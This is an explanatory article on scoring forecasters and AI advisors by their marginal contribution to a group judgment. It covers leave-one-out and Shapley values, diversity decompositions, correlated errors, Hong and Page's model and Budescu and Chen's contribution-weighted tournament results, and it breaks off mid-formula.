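# Scoring an AI advisor by its marginal contribution to a group judgment

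## What it means to score an advisor by what it adds

The marginal contribution of an advisor is a group's score with that advisor minus its score without. The advisor may be a person or an AI system, such as a forecaster on a panel or a program that reads scans alongside radiologists. The aggregate is the group's single judgment, and the aggregation rule is the procedure that produces it, which can be an average, a vote, a market or one person's decision. The more familiar score is standalone accuracy, which compares only the advisor's own judgments with the truth. The two scores can rank the same advisors in opposite orders.

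Suppose three advisors estimate the same quantity, all too low, with errors of −6, −4 and −5. If the group averages their estimates, its error is −5 and its squared error is 25. Adding a fourth advisor with an error of −2, more accurate than any of the three, changes the average error to −17/4 = −4.25 and reduces the squared error to about 18.1. Adding one with an error of +7 instead, less accurate than any of the three, changes the average error to −8/4 = −2 and reduces the squared error to 4. The advisor at −2 is far more accurate alone, with a squared error of 4 against 49, but the advisor at +7 makes the larger marginal contribution, reducing the group's squared error by 21 rather than about 6.9, because its error partly cancels the error the others share. How often a less accurate advisor contributes more depends on error correlation, the degree to which advisors err on the same questions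 and in the same direction.

### Why one question is not enough

One question isn't enough to judge either newcomer, because an advisor that always guesses high will look valuable whenever the group guesses low. Suppose that on a second question the original three err by +6, +4 and +5, while the newcomers err exactly as before. The inaccurate newcomer now raises the squared error from 25 to 30.25, a contribution of −5.25. The accurate one cuts it to about 10.6, a contribution of 14.4. Over the two questions, the accurate newcomer contributes 10.7 on average and the inaccurate one 7.9, so they rank in the same order as they did by standalone accuracy.

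Contributions that change sign from one question to the next are easy to find in real forecasts. Kim, Shandross and colleagues (2026), in *modelimportance*, describe software that calculates contributions to a combined forecast, and they demonstrate it on predictions of weekly flu admissions to hospitals in Massachusetts and Texas. One simple baseline model made the average forecast worse in three of the four cases, by about 20, 32 and 17 admissions, and better in the fourth by 182. Its mean contribution is therefore about +28, all of it owed to one forecast in which the only other model was even further off. (The software's developers had deleted two forecasts to show how it treats gaps, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic and are no verdict on the model.)

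The questions also have to be the same for everyone. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores from different sets of questions mix up a forecaster's skill with how predictable the events were. Contribution scores have the same problem, since an advisor that answers only the questions the group already gets right has little room to add anything.

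### Scores for probability forecasts

Squared error suits a quantity such as a count or a price. Many advisors instead give the probability that an event will happen, which is commonly scored with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Gneiting and Raftery reverse the sign and add up the squared differences for both possible outcomes, so the same forecast scores −0.08 or −1.28. Forecasters keep their ranking under either version, but contributions are twice as large under Gneiting and Raftery's.

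The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and higher is better. With natural logarithms, the 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 if it does not. The log score penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 100% to an event that fails to happen gets a Brier score of 1 and a log score of minus infinity. Subtracting an infinite score from another score gives no meaningful result, so the software of Kim and colleagues replaces any log score below −10 with −10 by default.

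Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70%, its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% worsens the expected score to 0.25, and reporting 100% worsens it to 0.30. Some intuitively appealing rules are improper. If the reward is the probability given to the actual outcome, the same forecaster can expect 0.58 for reporting 70% and 0.70 for reporting 100%. Gneiting and Raftery show that the version of this rule for continuous quantities is also improper.

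Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster rewarded for its own forecast gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. An advisor whose reward depends on the aggregate may do better by exaggerating to move the average towards what it believes. This is one reason that scoring advisors by their contribution changes their behaviour.

### Leave-one-out contribution and the Shapley value

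Contributions are easier to read when higher always means better. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, accordingly put a minus sign in front of error scores, so that a positive contribution means that the advisor improves the aggregate. Write v(S) for the score, in this orientation, of the aggregate that a group S produces, and N for the group of all n advisors. The leave-one-out contribution of advisor i is its marginal contribution to the group that contains everyone else:

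LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

The Shapley value looks at smaller groups as well. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide winnings among players who cooperate. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Imagine the advisors entering a room one at a time, in random order. Each gets credit for the change in the group's score at the moment it enters, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order:

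φ(i) = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, including the empty group, and s is the number of advisors in S. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S enter before i, because there are s! ways to arrange the advisors before i and (n − s − 1)! ways to arrange those after.

Shapley did not start from this formula. He laid down four conditions for a fair division and proved that only one rule meets them all. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives them in plain terms, which carry over to advisors as follows:

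- Efficiency: the shares add up to the score of the full group.
- Symmetry: two advisors that add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Null player: an advisor that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: when a total is the sum of two separate scores, an advisor's share of the total is the sum of its shares of each.

Serrano considers additivity the condition with the least ethical content, more a mathematical convenience than a principle of fairness. It is probably the most useful of the four for scoring advisors, because it lets an evaluator calculate contributions one test item at a time and then sum them, as *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) points out for training data. The Shapley value's claim to fairness does not depend on additivity. Serrano reports a 1985 theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young, who replaced additivity and the null-player condition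 with the requirement that a player's share depend only on its own marginal contributions, and showed that the Shapley value is still the only rule that qualifies.

### Two identical advisors and a different one

The two measures differ when advisors duplicate each other. Suppose A and A′ are identical advisors, and B knows something else. Including A, A′ or both adds 6 to a group's score, and including B always adds 4, so the full group scores 10. Removing either A or A′ leaves the score at 10, because the other supplies the same information. Removing B lowers it to 6. The leave-one-out contributions are therefore 0 for A, 0 for A′ and 4 for B.

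For the Shapley value, the six possible orders of arrival give these credits:

| Order of arrival | A adds | A′ adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A′, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A, B, A′ | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, A′ | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A′, A, B | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A′, B, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, A′, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The Shapley values are 3, 3 and 4, which sum to the group's 10. The leave-one-out contributions sum to only 4, so they leave 6 of the 10 unassigned.

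A manager who has to cut one advisor should use leave-one-out scores. Removing either A or A′ would not reduce the group's value, but removing B would. The zero scores for A and A′ apply only to a single cut, though. Once A′ is gone, A's leave-one-out contribution rises from 0 to 6, so a manager who dismissed both because each scored zero would be left with a group worth 4.

The Shapley value is the better basis for sharing credit or a fee, because A and A′ supply 6 between them and neither has the stronger claim. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) favours it on these grounds for copyright owners whose works are used to train a model, since two owners of nearly identical data would each have a leave-one-out score close to zero. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026), which is about training language models on their own attempts at a problem, proves that each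 of m duplicate attempts receives exactly 1/m of the value they create together.

However, Shapley values are a poor guide to which advisors to pick. If A's information were worth 10 instead of 6, the values would be 5 for A, 5 for A′ and 4 for B. The two advisors with the highest values would be A and A′, who together are worth 10, while A and B together are worth 14. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) makes this argument about training data. One of its tests was to choose ten data points that covered as many of ten distinct groups as possible. Choosing the points with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 groups, while choosing each point for what it added to those already chosen covered 9.7. Fixed scores, whether leave-one-out or Shapley, don't change as items are chosen, so they can't reflect that a second copy of something is worth less than the first.

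Leave-one-out contributions can also add up to more than the total value. Shapley used the example of a market in gloves, where a pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. With one owner of a left glove and one of a right glove, removing either owner loses the whole dollar, so each has a leave-one-out contribution of $1 and the two sum to $2. Their Shapley values are 50 cents each. If a second owner of a right glove joins, the leave-one-out contribution of each right-glove owner is zero, but their Shapley values are still about 17 cents each, compared with about 67 cents for the left-glove owner. Left and right gloves are complements, because having one raises the value of the other, while two right gloves are substitutes. Information from different advisors can also be complementary or substitutable.

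The Shapley value's efficiency property assumes that the empty group scores zero, but a group with no advisors makes no judgment to score. Kim and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, leave the empty group out of the formula and rescale the weights. This change matters in small groups. In the example above, it would lower A and A′ to 1.5 each and leave B at 4, so the shares would sum to 7. One can keep the original formula by giving the empty group a default forecast, such as 50% on a yes-or-no question, and defining v(S) as the group's improvement on that default.

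### What a contribution score belongs to

An advisor's contribution score, unlike its standalone accuracy, depends on the group it joins and on the aggregation rule. In the opening example, the newcomer at −2 is more accurate than the newcomer at +7 and contributes 6.9 to the original group of three. But if the newcomer at +7 joins first, the average error becomes −2. Adding the newcomer at −2 leaves it there, so that advisor contributes nothing to the group of four, though its own estimate has not changed. If the original three are combined with a newcomer by taking the median instead of the mean, either newcomer moves the group's error from −5 to −4.5, and both contribute exactly 4.75.

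The zero scores for A and A′ also depend on the aggregation rule. They hold only if the group counts repeated information once, whereas in a plain average a copy doubles the weight of the view it repeats. With a plain average, a second newcomer at +7 would contribute about 4, compared with 21 for the first, and a third would make the aggregate slightly worse.

Some evaluators of language models have started to build this dependence into their measures. *Compositional RL* (2026) contrasts a model's "individual strength", the usual basis for rankings, with its "compositional strength", defined as the model's Shapley share of what a whole team of models achieves on a given task with a given method of collaboration. Calculating this share exactly requires scoring every possible group, or 1,023 groups for ten models, so the paper estimates it by leave-one-out and reports that the estimates correlate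 with the exact values. One would expect this shortcut to fail when a team has near-copies among its models.

### Which score to go by

Anyone who chooses, trains or pays an AI advisor for a group needs to know when contribution is the better measure, when it misleads, and how many questions it takes to estimate a contribution well enough to act on it.

The argument for scoring an advisor by its contribution is that people act on the group's combined judgment. Kim and colleagues observe that in joint forecasting projects, the combined forecast is often the only one anyone uses or publishes. An accurate advisor that repeats what the group already knows can top every ranking of individual accuracy without ever changing a decision. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that testing an AI system in isolation undervalues skills such as asking a human partner useful questions, and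 that developers would have more reason to build those skills if evaluators scored the team.

One advantage of standalone accuracy is that it doesn't change when an advisor moves to another group or when other advisors join or leave. It also gives no credit for errors that happen to offset the group's. If the three original advisors noticed that they were guessing low and each added 5, their average would be exactly right, and the newcomer at +7 would raise the squared error from 0 to about 3.1. Its contribution of 21 depended on a bias the group could have corrected without it. Contribution is also harder to measure in a large group. In an average of fifty advisors, the last to join moves the aggregate by only a fiftieth of the distance between its estimate and the average of the others, and it can take many questions to distinguish such a small effect from chance.

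## When a less accurate advisor improves the group

In the opening example, the newcomer at +7 improved the group because its error offset the errors of the other three. *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) gives a general rule for this effect. The squared error of an average equals the members' average squared error minus their diversity, which is the variance of their estimates. The paper is about neural networks, but the rule is simple algebra and holds for numerical estimates from any source.

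### The error of an average

Write e(i) for advisor i's error, E for the error of the average, and d(i) for the gap between the advisor's estimate and the average. Each advisor's error is the sum of the other two quantities, e(i) = E + d(i), and squaring both sides gives

e(i)² = E² + 2E·d(i) + d(i)²

Now average this over all the advisors. The middle term vanishes, because gaps from an average always sum to zero. Rearranging what remains gives the identity:

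E² = average of e(i)² − average of d(i)²

Suppose the true value is 20 and three advisors estimate 18, 21 and 24. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. Their estimates average 21, and the squared gaps from 21 are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. The squared error of the average is therefore 7 − 6 = 1, which matches (21 − 20)². The table compares these estimates with three other sets.

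| Estimates (true value 20) | Members' average squared error | Diversity | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 21, 24 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 15, 21, 27 | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| 18, 21, 30 | 35 | 26 | 9 |
| 22, 25, 28 | 31 | 6 | 25 |

Diversity is never negative, so the squared error of a group's average is never larger than the mean squared error of its members. The average can still do worse than the best member, as in the third row, where the advisor at 21 has a squared error of 1 and the group has a squared error of 9. The identity also applies to the Brier score of an average of probabilities, because that score is a squared error.

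More disagreement does not necessarily make a group more accurate, because extra diversity usually raises the members' average error too. Moving the outer estimates from 18 and 24 to 15 and 27 adds 18 to both the diversity and the average squared error, so the group's error stays the same. Moving only the highest estimate, from 24 to 30, adds 20 to the diversity and 28 to the average squared error, so the group's squared error rises by 8.

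Krogh and Vedelsby note that more disagreement helps if it does not increase the individual errors. To create disagreement, they trained five networks on 200 examples of a simple function, withholding a different 40 from each. The networks disagreed more, but each had less to learn from. Their average was about as accurate as when every network saw all 200 examples. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes made the average more accurate and sometimes less.

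Diversity is useful in practice because anyone can calculate it before the truth is known. A wide spread shows that the members' own estimates have large errors on average, since their average squared error cannot be smaller than their diversity. Estimates with a narrow spread can still be wrong. Those in the last row of the table are as close together as those in the first, but all three are too high and their average is off by 5.

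The identity also splits a marginal contribution into the change in the members' diversity minus the change in their average squared error. When the newcomer at +7 joined the three advisors at −6, −4 and −5, diversity rose by about 26.8 and average squared error rose by about 5.8, so the contribution was 21. For the newcomer at −2, diversity rose by only 1.5 and average squared error fell by 5.4. Researchers who combine forecasts from language models still use the identity to explain why one model adds more than another, as in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026).

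### How correlated errors limit a group

The identity describes one question at a time. Over many questions, how far averaging helps depends on the advisors' error correlation. Take n advisors who are all unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero in the long run. Let each have an error variance (the long-run average of its squared error) of s², and let each pair have an error correlation of r. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

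[n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] / n² = s² (r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding advisors shrinks the second term but not the first, r·s². The table shows the error variance of the average as a share of one advisor's error variance.

| Error correlation | 2 advisors | 10 advisors | 100 advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

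If advisors' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten advisors reduces the error variance only to 0.82 of a single advisor's, and adding ninety more barely changes it. Two advisors with uncorrelated errors do much better than a hundred correlated ones. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the advisors share.

An eleventh advisor, just as accurate as the first ten and just as correlated with them, would add little to a group like this, lowering the variance of the average only from 0.820 to 0.818. If the newcomer's errors were instead typically twice as large as the others', giving an error variance of 4, but uncorrelated with them, the variance would fall to (82 + 4)/121, or about 0.71. That reduction is about sixty times as large. The uncorrelated newcomer would improve the average even if its errors were typically four times as large as the others'.

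This is the simplest argument for contribution scores, and it depends heavily on the assumption of zero correlation. If the newcomer's errors were twice as large and had a correlation of 0.8 with each of the others, the variance would rise to about 0.98, and the group would be better off without it. Both newcomers are equally accurate, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. Kim and colleagues split the leave-one-out contribution in a similar way, into terms for the models' own accuracy and terms for how much their errors overlap.

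### Two advisors of unequal accuracy

The economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger studied the problem of combining two forecasts in 1969, and the two-advisor case gives a simple test. Let both advisors be unbiased, with typical errors (standard deviations) of 1 for the better one and 1.5 for the weaker. If the group takes a plain average, its error variance is

(1 + 2.25 + 2 × 1.5 × r) / 4

The variance of the equally weighted average is below 1, the variance of the better advisor alone, only if r is less than 0.25. Above that, the group should ignore the weaker advisor or give it less than half the weight.

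A group that knows the error sizes and the correlation can choose the weights that minimize the variance. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, give the formula. With a for the better advisor's typical error and b for the weaker's, the best weight on the weaker advisor is

(a² − r·a·b) / (a² + b² − 2r·a·b)

The weight is positive when r is less than a/b, here 1/1.5 or about 0.67. The weaker advisor can therefore help the group over a much wider range of correlations than under the plain average.

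| Error correlation | Variance of plain average | Best weight on weaker advisor | Variance with best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| 0.67 | 1.31 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.41 | −0.24 | 0.95 |

At a correlation of 0.5, whether the same advisor helps or harms the group depends only on the aggregation rule. Its contribution is −0.19 under a plain average and about +0.04 under the best weights.

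The negative weight in the last row makes sense when two advisors tend to err in the same direction and one of them errs further. If the weaker advisor's estimate is above the better advisor's, that suggests both are too high, so the best guess is somewhat below the better advisor's estimate. Krogh and Vedelsby don't allow negative weights, so they give a weight of zero to an advisor that is too inaccurate or too closely correlated with the rest.

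In practice, nobody knows the true error sizes and correlations, and the best weights are very sensitive to them. If two advisors are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, each should get a weight of 50%. But if a small sample makes one advisor's typical error look 10% larger than the other's, the formula cuts that advisor's weight to about 4%. With uncorrelated errors, the same mistake would cut it only to 45%. Huang and colleagues report that earlier research found this instability greatest when two forecasters are about equally accurate and highly correlated. For this reason, a plain average often beats weights that are better in theory. Huang and colleagues propose a statistical test that keeps the plain average unless the track record is long enough to justify different weights.

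### Hong and Page's problem solvers

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, present a well-known model that seems to support a much stronger conclusion, that a group picked at random can beat a group of the best individuals. The task is to find a high value on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver is a simple search procedure with an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, which makes 1,320 possible procedures. A solver with the list (1, 4, 11) looks one point ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then tries four points ahead, then eleven, and repeats the list until none of the three steps finds a higher value. Its score is the average value of the points where it stops, over all possible starting points.

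In Hong and Page's model, the solvers in a group take turns. When one gets stuck, the next continues from the same point, and the search ends only when no member can find an improvement. Hong and Page compared a group of the ten solvers who scored best individually to a group of ten picked at random. They measured diversity by how often two solvers had different numbers in the same position on their lists, which is unrelated to the spread of estimates around an average.

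| Average of 50 trials | Score of best solvers | Score of random solvers | Diversity of best | Diversity of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, steps up to 12 | 92.6 | 94.5 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 solvers, steps up to 12 | 93.8 | 94.7 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 solvers, steps up to 20 | 93.5 | 96.1 | 74% | 94% |

The result is easy to reproduce. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, ran the model on 1,000 random rings with groups of nine, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. But the solvers differed very little in ability. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. Choosing solvers at random lowered average individual ability by only about 1.5 points, while working as a group added roughly 9 points to the random group's score. The model therefore tests diversity against a small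 advantage in ability.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on these conditions:

- Every solver ends at a point at least as good as the one where it started, and running the same solver again changes nothing.
- No solver finds the best point from every start.
- For every point except the best, at least one solver moves away from it.
- One solver has the highest individual score, with no ties.

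Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees group sizes for which a random group beats the best solvers from a larger random draw. The proof lets both the group and the draw become very large. A large enough random group almost certainly includes every type of solver, so it never gets stuck short of the best point. The best solvers from a much larger draw are all copies of the single best type, so they get stuck wherever one copy does.

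In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem is false as stated. Her counterexample has four points with values 1, 2, 2 and 3, and three solvers who meet all the conditions but can move back and forth between the two points worth 2 without ever reaching 3. Ruling out ties in value repairs the theorem. Thompson argued that the repaired version is trivial, because it compares a group containing every type of solver with many copies of one. In her view, the theorem has no bearing on hiring, since an employer cannot hire fifty copies of the same applicant.

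Thompson also argued that the theorem does not explain the simulation. On a random ring, solvers usually can't reach the highest point from the second-highest, so every solver that lands on the second-highest gets stuck, which breaks the third condition. She then tested whether diversity explained the random groups' success. If it did, groups chosen to be as diverse as possible should do even better, but in her runs they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

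According to Grim and colleagues, Page showed in 2015 how to work around the problem of ties, and Daniel Kuehn argued in 2017 that the other objections do little to undermine how political theorists use the result. Grim and colleagues also report that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones, which answers Thompson's suggestion that the benefit comes from randomness alone. Her test still shows that the 2004 paper's diversity measure is a poor guide to choosing a group.

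Grim and colleagues' own objection seems more important for anyone choosing advisors. On a random ring, success on one problem does not predict success on the next. In one run, all nine top solvers had the steps 4 and 12 on their lists, but no top solver on the next two rings had either number. Grim and colleagues suggest that the "best" solvers are the luckiest. When they made neighbouring points similar in value, so that a good solver on one ring tended to be good on others, groups of the best typically won. Which group won also depended on how the members worked together and how many search procedures were available. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

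The result does not directly apply to averaged predictions. In the relay, the group can check the value of each point, and a solver that finds nothing better leaves the group at its current point. Forecasters cannot check which prediction is better until the outcome is known, and every estimate affects the average, including bad ones.

As in Hong and Page's model, choosing advisors by individual accuracy can produce a group whose members make the same mistakes. Suppose the ten most accurate advisors in a pool each have an error variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between any two advisors' errors. The error of their average has a variance of 0.82. Ten random advisors with errors 20% larger would beat them only if their own error correlation were below about 0.52. This follows from the correlation formula and doesn't depend on Hong and Page's theorem. Their paper does clearly state the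 principle behind contribution scores, that a person's value to a group depends on their ability to improve the collective decision.

### Diversity as part of a trade-off

If diversity reliably predicted how well a group would do, an evaluator could use disagreement alone to estimate each advisor's contribution. Ludmila Kuncheva and Christopher Whitaker tested this idea in 2003 on ensembles of classifiers, which are groups of programs that each assign an item to a category and then combine their answers. They checked how closely each of many proposed diversity measures tracked the ensemble's error. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) reports that no measure proved more successful than the others, and that researchers were still proposing new ones almost twenty years later.

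Wood and colleagues offer an explanation of what diversity can and cannot do. Imagine training the same model many times on different samples of data. Its bias is the error of its typical prediction, and its variance is the scatter of its predictions around the typical one. For squared error and several other scores, they prove that, apart from noise that no model could predict,

expected error of the group = average bias + average variance − diversity

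More diversity therefore improves the group only if bias and variance stay fixed. Adding more models of the same kind keeps them roughly fixed. In an experiment with decision trees that predicted house prices, bias and variance stayed constant as the number of trees grew, and the whole improvement came from diversity. Keeping the number of trees at ten and making each one deeper changed bias, variance and diversity together.

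In another experiment, they compared groups of small neural networks with groups of larger ones at recognizing handwritten digits. The small networks were considerably more diverse, but the larger ones had so much less bias and variance that they performed better as a group. An evaluator who rewarded diversity would have picked the worse group.

For the log score with yes-or-no forecasts, the exact decomposition requires the group to average the logarithms of the odds, instead of the probabilities, and convert the result back into a probability. Forecasts of 70% and 97% then combine to about 90%, compared with 83.5% under a plain average. A plain average of probabilities still scores at least as well as the group's members do on average, but the size of the benefit depends on the outcome, so one can no longer calculate it from the forecasts alone.

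Majority votes are harder still. Wood and colleagues prove that no measure of disagreement can give the benefit of voting unless it takes the right answers into account. A small example shows why. Three advisors answer ten yes-or-no questions, and each gets six right. In both of the following cases they split two to one on six questions:

| | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
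|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 of 10 |
| Case B | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 of 10 |

The advisors are equally accurate in the two cases and disagree equally often. In case A the dissenter is always wrong, and voting raises accuracy from 60% to 80%. In case B the dissenter is always right, and voting lowers accuracy to 40%. A majority vote can therefore do worse than its average member, which can't happen when estimates are averaged and scored by squared error. We can tell whether an advisor's dissent is helping only by checking it against the right answers.

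## Weighting human forecasters by their contribution in a geopolitical tournament

Forecasting tournaments make that check possible because every question eventually gets an answer. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) used the answers to past questions to calculate each forecaster's leave-one-out contribution to the crowd's average. Their method, the contribution-weighted model, then used those contributions to weight the forecasters on other questions. If contributions reflect a lasting ability, the weighted crowd should beat a plain average on those other questions.

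### One round of the model

Budescu and Chen score forecasts from 0 (worst) to 100 (perfect). On a yes-or-no question the score equals 100 × (1 − Brier score), so a forecast of 50% always scores 75. The model has four steps:

1. On each resolved question, score the crowd's average with and without each forecaster to get that forecaster's contribution.
2. Average each forecaster's contributions over all the questions they answered.
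3. Drop everyone whose average contribution is not positive.
4. Weight the remaining forecasters in proportion to their contributions.

Suppose forecasters A, B and C answered two questions, each about an event that later happened. Their average forecast was 80% on the first question, which scores 96, and 40% on the second, which scores 64.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast on question 1 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
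| Crowd's score without this forecaster | 93.75 | 96 | 97.75 |
| Contribution on question 1 | +2.25 | 0 | −1.75 |
| Forecast on question 2 | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Crowd's score without this forecaster | 64 | 75 | 51 |
| Contribution on question 2 | 0 | −11 | +13 |
| Average contribution | +1.125 | −5.5 | +5.625 |
| Weight on the next question | 1/6 | 0 | 5/6 |

On a third question, A gives 60%, B 30% and C 90%. The plain average is 60%, but the weighted average is 85%. Weighting the forecasters in proportion to their own average scores (81.5, 66 and 87.5) would give 63%, close to the plain average.

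C gets most of the weight despite having the worst forecast on question 1. The crowd was nearly right on that question, so C did little damage. On question 2 the crowd was wrong, and C was the only one above 50%.

### Volunteers and professional economists

For their first study, Budescu and Chen took forecasts from Forecasting ACE, a website where volunteers gave probabilities for events in politics, business, military affairs and other fields. By January 2012, 1,233 people had made forecasts about 104 events. Budescu and Chen calculated contributions only for the 420 who had answered at least ten questions, because a short record can depend mostly on luck. For example, if home teams win 60% of games, there is a 37% chance that they win five or fewer out of ten.

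To forecast each event, Budescu and Chen set the weights using only the other events. They compared six ways of combining the forecasts:

| Crowd | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Positive contributors (about 220), weighted by contribution | 88.26 |
| Positive contributors, plain average | 86.46 |
| All 420, plain average | 83.73 |
| All 1,233, plain average | 83.62 |
| About 220 forecasters, weighted by their own past scores | 80.07 |
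| All 420, weighted by their own past scores | 77.35 |

Weighting forecasters by contribution closed 28% of the gap between the plain average's score and a perfect 100, equivalent to cutting the mean Brier score from about 0.163 to 0.117. Most of the gain came from choosing whom to include. A plain average of only the positive contributors closed 17% of the gap, about 60% of the improvement from weighting.

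The evidence that forecasters' contributions persist is the improvement on events that were not used to calculate the weights. The number of positive contributors is not enough on its own, because luck would have given roughly half of the 420 forecasters a positive contribution even if they had all been equally good.

This test let later events influence the weights for earlier ones, which is impossible in a live tournament. Budescu and Chen therefore ran a second test on 90 new events, updating the weights after each event was resolved. The mean score rose from 83.56 with a plain average to 87.90 with weighting, and the weighted forecast was better on 71 of the 90 events. They report this as a 39% improvement, although their formula from the first test gives 26% for these mean scores. The gains were in military, political and policy questions. Scores on business questions barely changed,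 and on 16 economic questions the weighted forecast did worse than the plain average, scoring 78.59 against 83.73.

The second study used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters from 1999 to 2011. Each quarter, economists spread their probabilities over ranges of inflation and growth, and Budescu and Chen weighted them by their contributions in earlier years. For inflation, weighting raised the score from 57.86 to 60.97. The gain was smaller than in the first study, and the starting score was barely above the 57.15 earned by spreading the probability equally over the seven ranges. Weighting can't supply knowledge that the forecasters lack, and for growth, both the plain and the weighted average scored below an equal spread, with no statistically significant difference between them.

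### Small selected crowds

Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed averaging only the three to six forecasters with the best past accuracy. Budescu and Chen tried selecting forecasters by contribution instead. On inflation, a plain average of the top six contributors scored 62.57, better than the full weighted model. Weighting those six by contribution lowered the score to 61.62, and crowds of fewer than three did worse than a plain average of everyone. But the best size was known only in hindsight, so the result probably overstates the gain for an organizer who had to choose the size in advance.

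### The Good Judgment Project

In *Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model*, Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) tested the method on a larger tournament funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The forecasters belonged to the Good Judgment Project, the tournament's winner, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Some worked alone and others in teams, and some were trained in probabilistic reasoning. In the second year, some teams also had professional coaches. The mean scores below come from *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, a presentation of this work by Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues.

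| Group | Plain average | Weighted by own past scores | Weighted by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, alone, untrained | 87.98 | 90.69 | 94.08 |
| 2012–13, alone, trained | 90.61 | 92.84 | 96.64 |
| 2012–13, teams, untrained | 90.77 | 93.40 | 95.20 |
| 2012–13, teams, trained | 93.12 | 95.20 | 97.23 |
| 2013–14, alone, untrained | 89.82 | 91.83 | 93.67 |
| 2013–14, alone, trained | 90.67 | 92.38 | 93.33 |
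| 2013–14, teams, no coach | 95.30 | 95.67 | 95.77 |
| 2013–14, teams, coach | 95.13 | 95.09 | 95.67 |

Contribution weights had the best score in all eight groups, but their lead over accuracy weights shrank. They closed between 27% and 53% of the gap that accuracy weights left in the first year, and between 2% and 23% in the second. Accuracy weights also did much better than in the Forecasting ACE study, beating the plain average in seven of the eight groups. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model works best when training or teamwork has given the crowd more expertise. The first-year results support this, but in the second year the trained individuals scored slightly lower than the untrained ones.

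Chen and colleagues also found that the model worked on forecasts made early, midway and late in the period a question was open, and in simulations with dishonest forecasters. Someone who misleads the crowd from the start soon has a negative contribution and drops out of the average. This protection would be weaker against a forecaster who first built up a good record.

To estimate the savings, the researchers had every forecaster answer some practice questions and only a few continue. Among the trained individuals of 2013–14, keeping the top 20 contributors after 25 practice questions saved 57% of the cost, and the model scored 95.29 on 36 further questions. Keeping 15 people chosen at random after 40 practice questions saved 46% and gave a score of 93.97. A record of 25 to 40 questions was therefore enough to be useful. Building such a record can take a long time, since some Forecasting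 ACE questions stayed open for six months.

### How contribution differs from accuracy

Budescu and Chen argue that the model works because it identifies people who consistently outperform the crowd. To test this, they simulated forecasts with the same mean and spread on each event as the real ones, but with no consistently better forecasters. The model did worse on the simulated forecasts than on the real ones.

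That account sounds much like a search for accurate people, and a little algebra shows how close the two are. In a plain average of n forecasters, a forecaster's contribution on a yes-or-no question satisfies

n × contribution = (own score − score of the others' average) + (1 − 1/n) × 100 × d²

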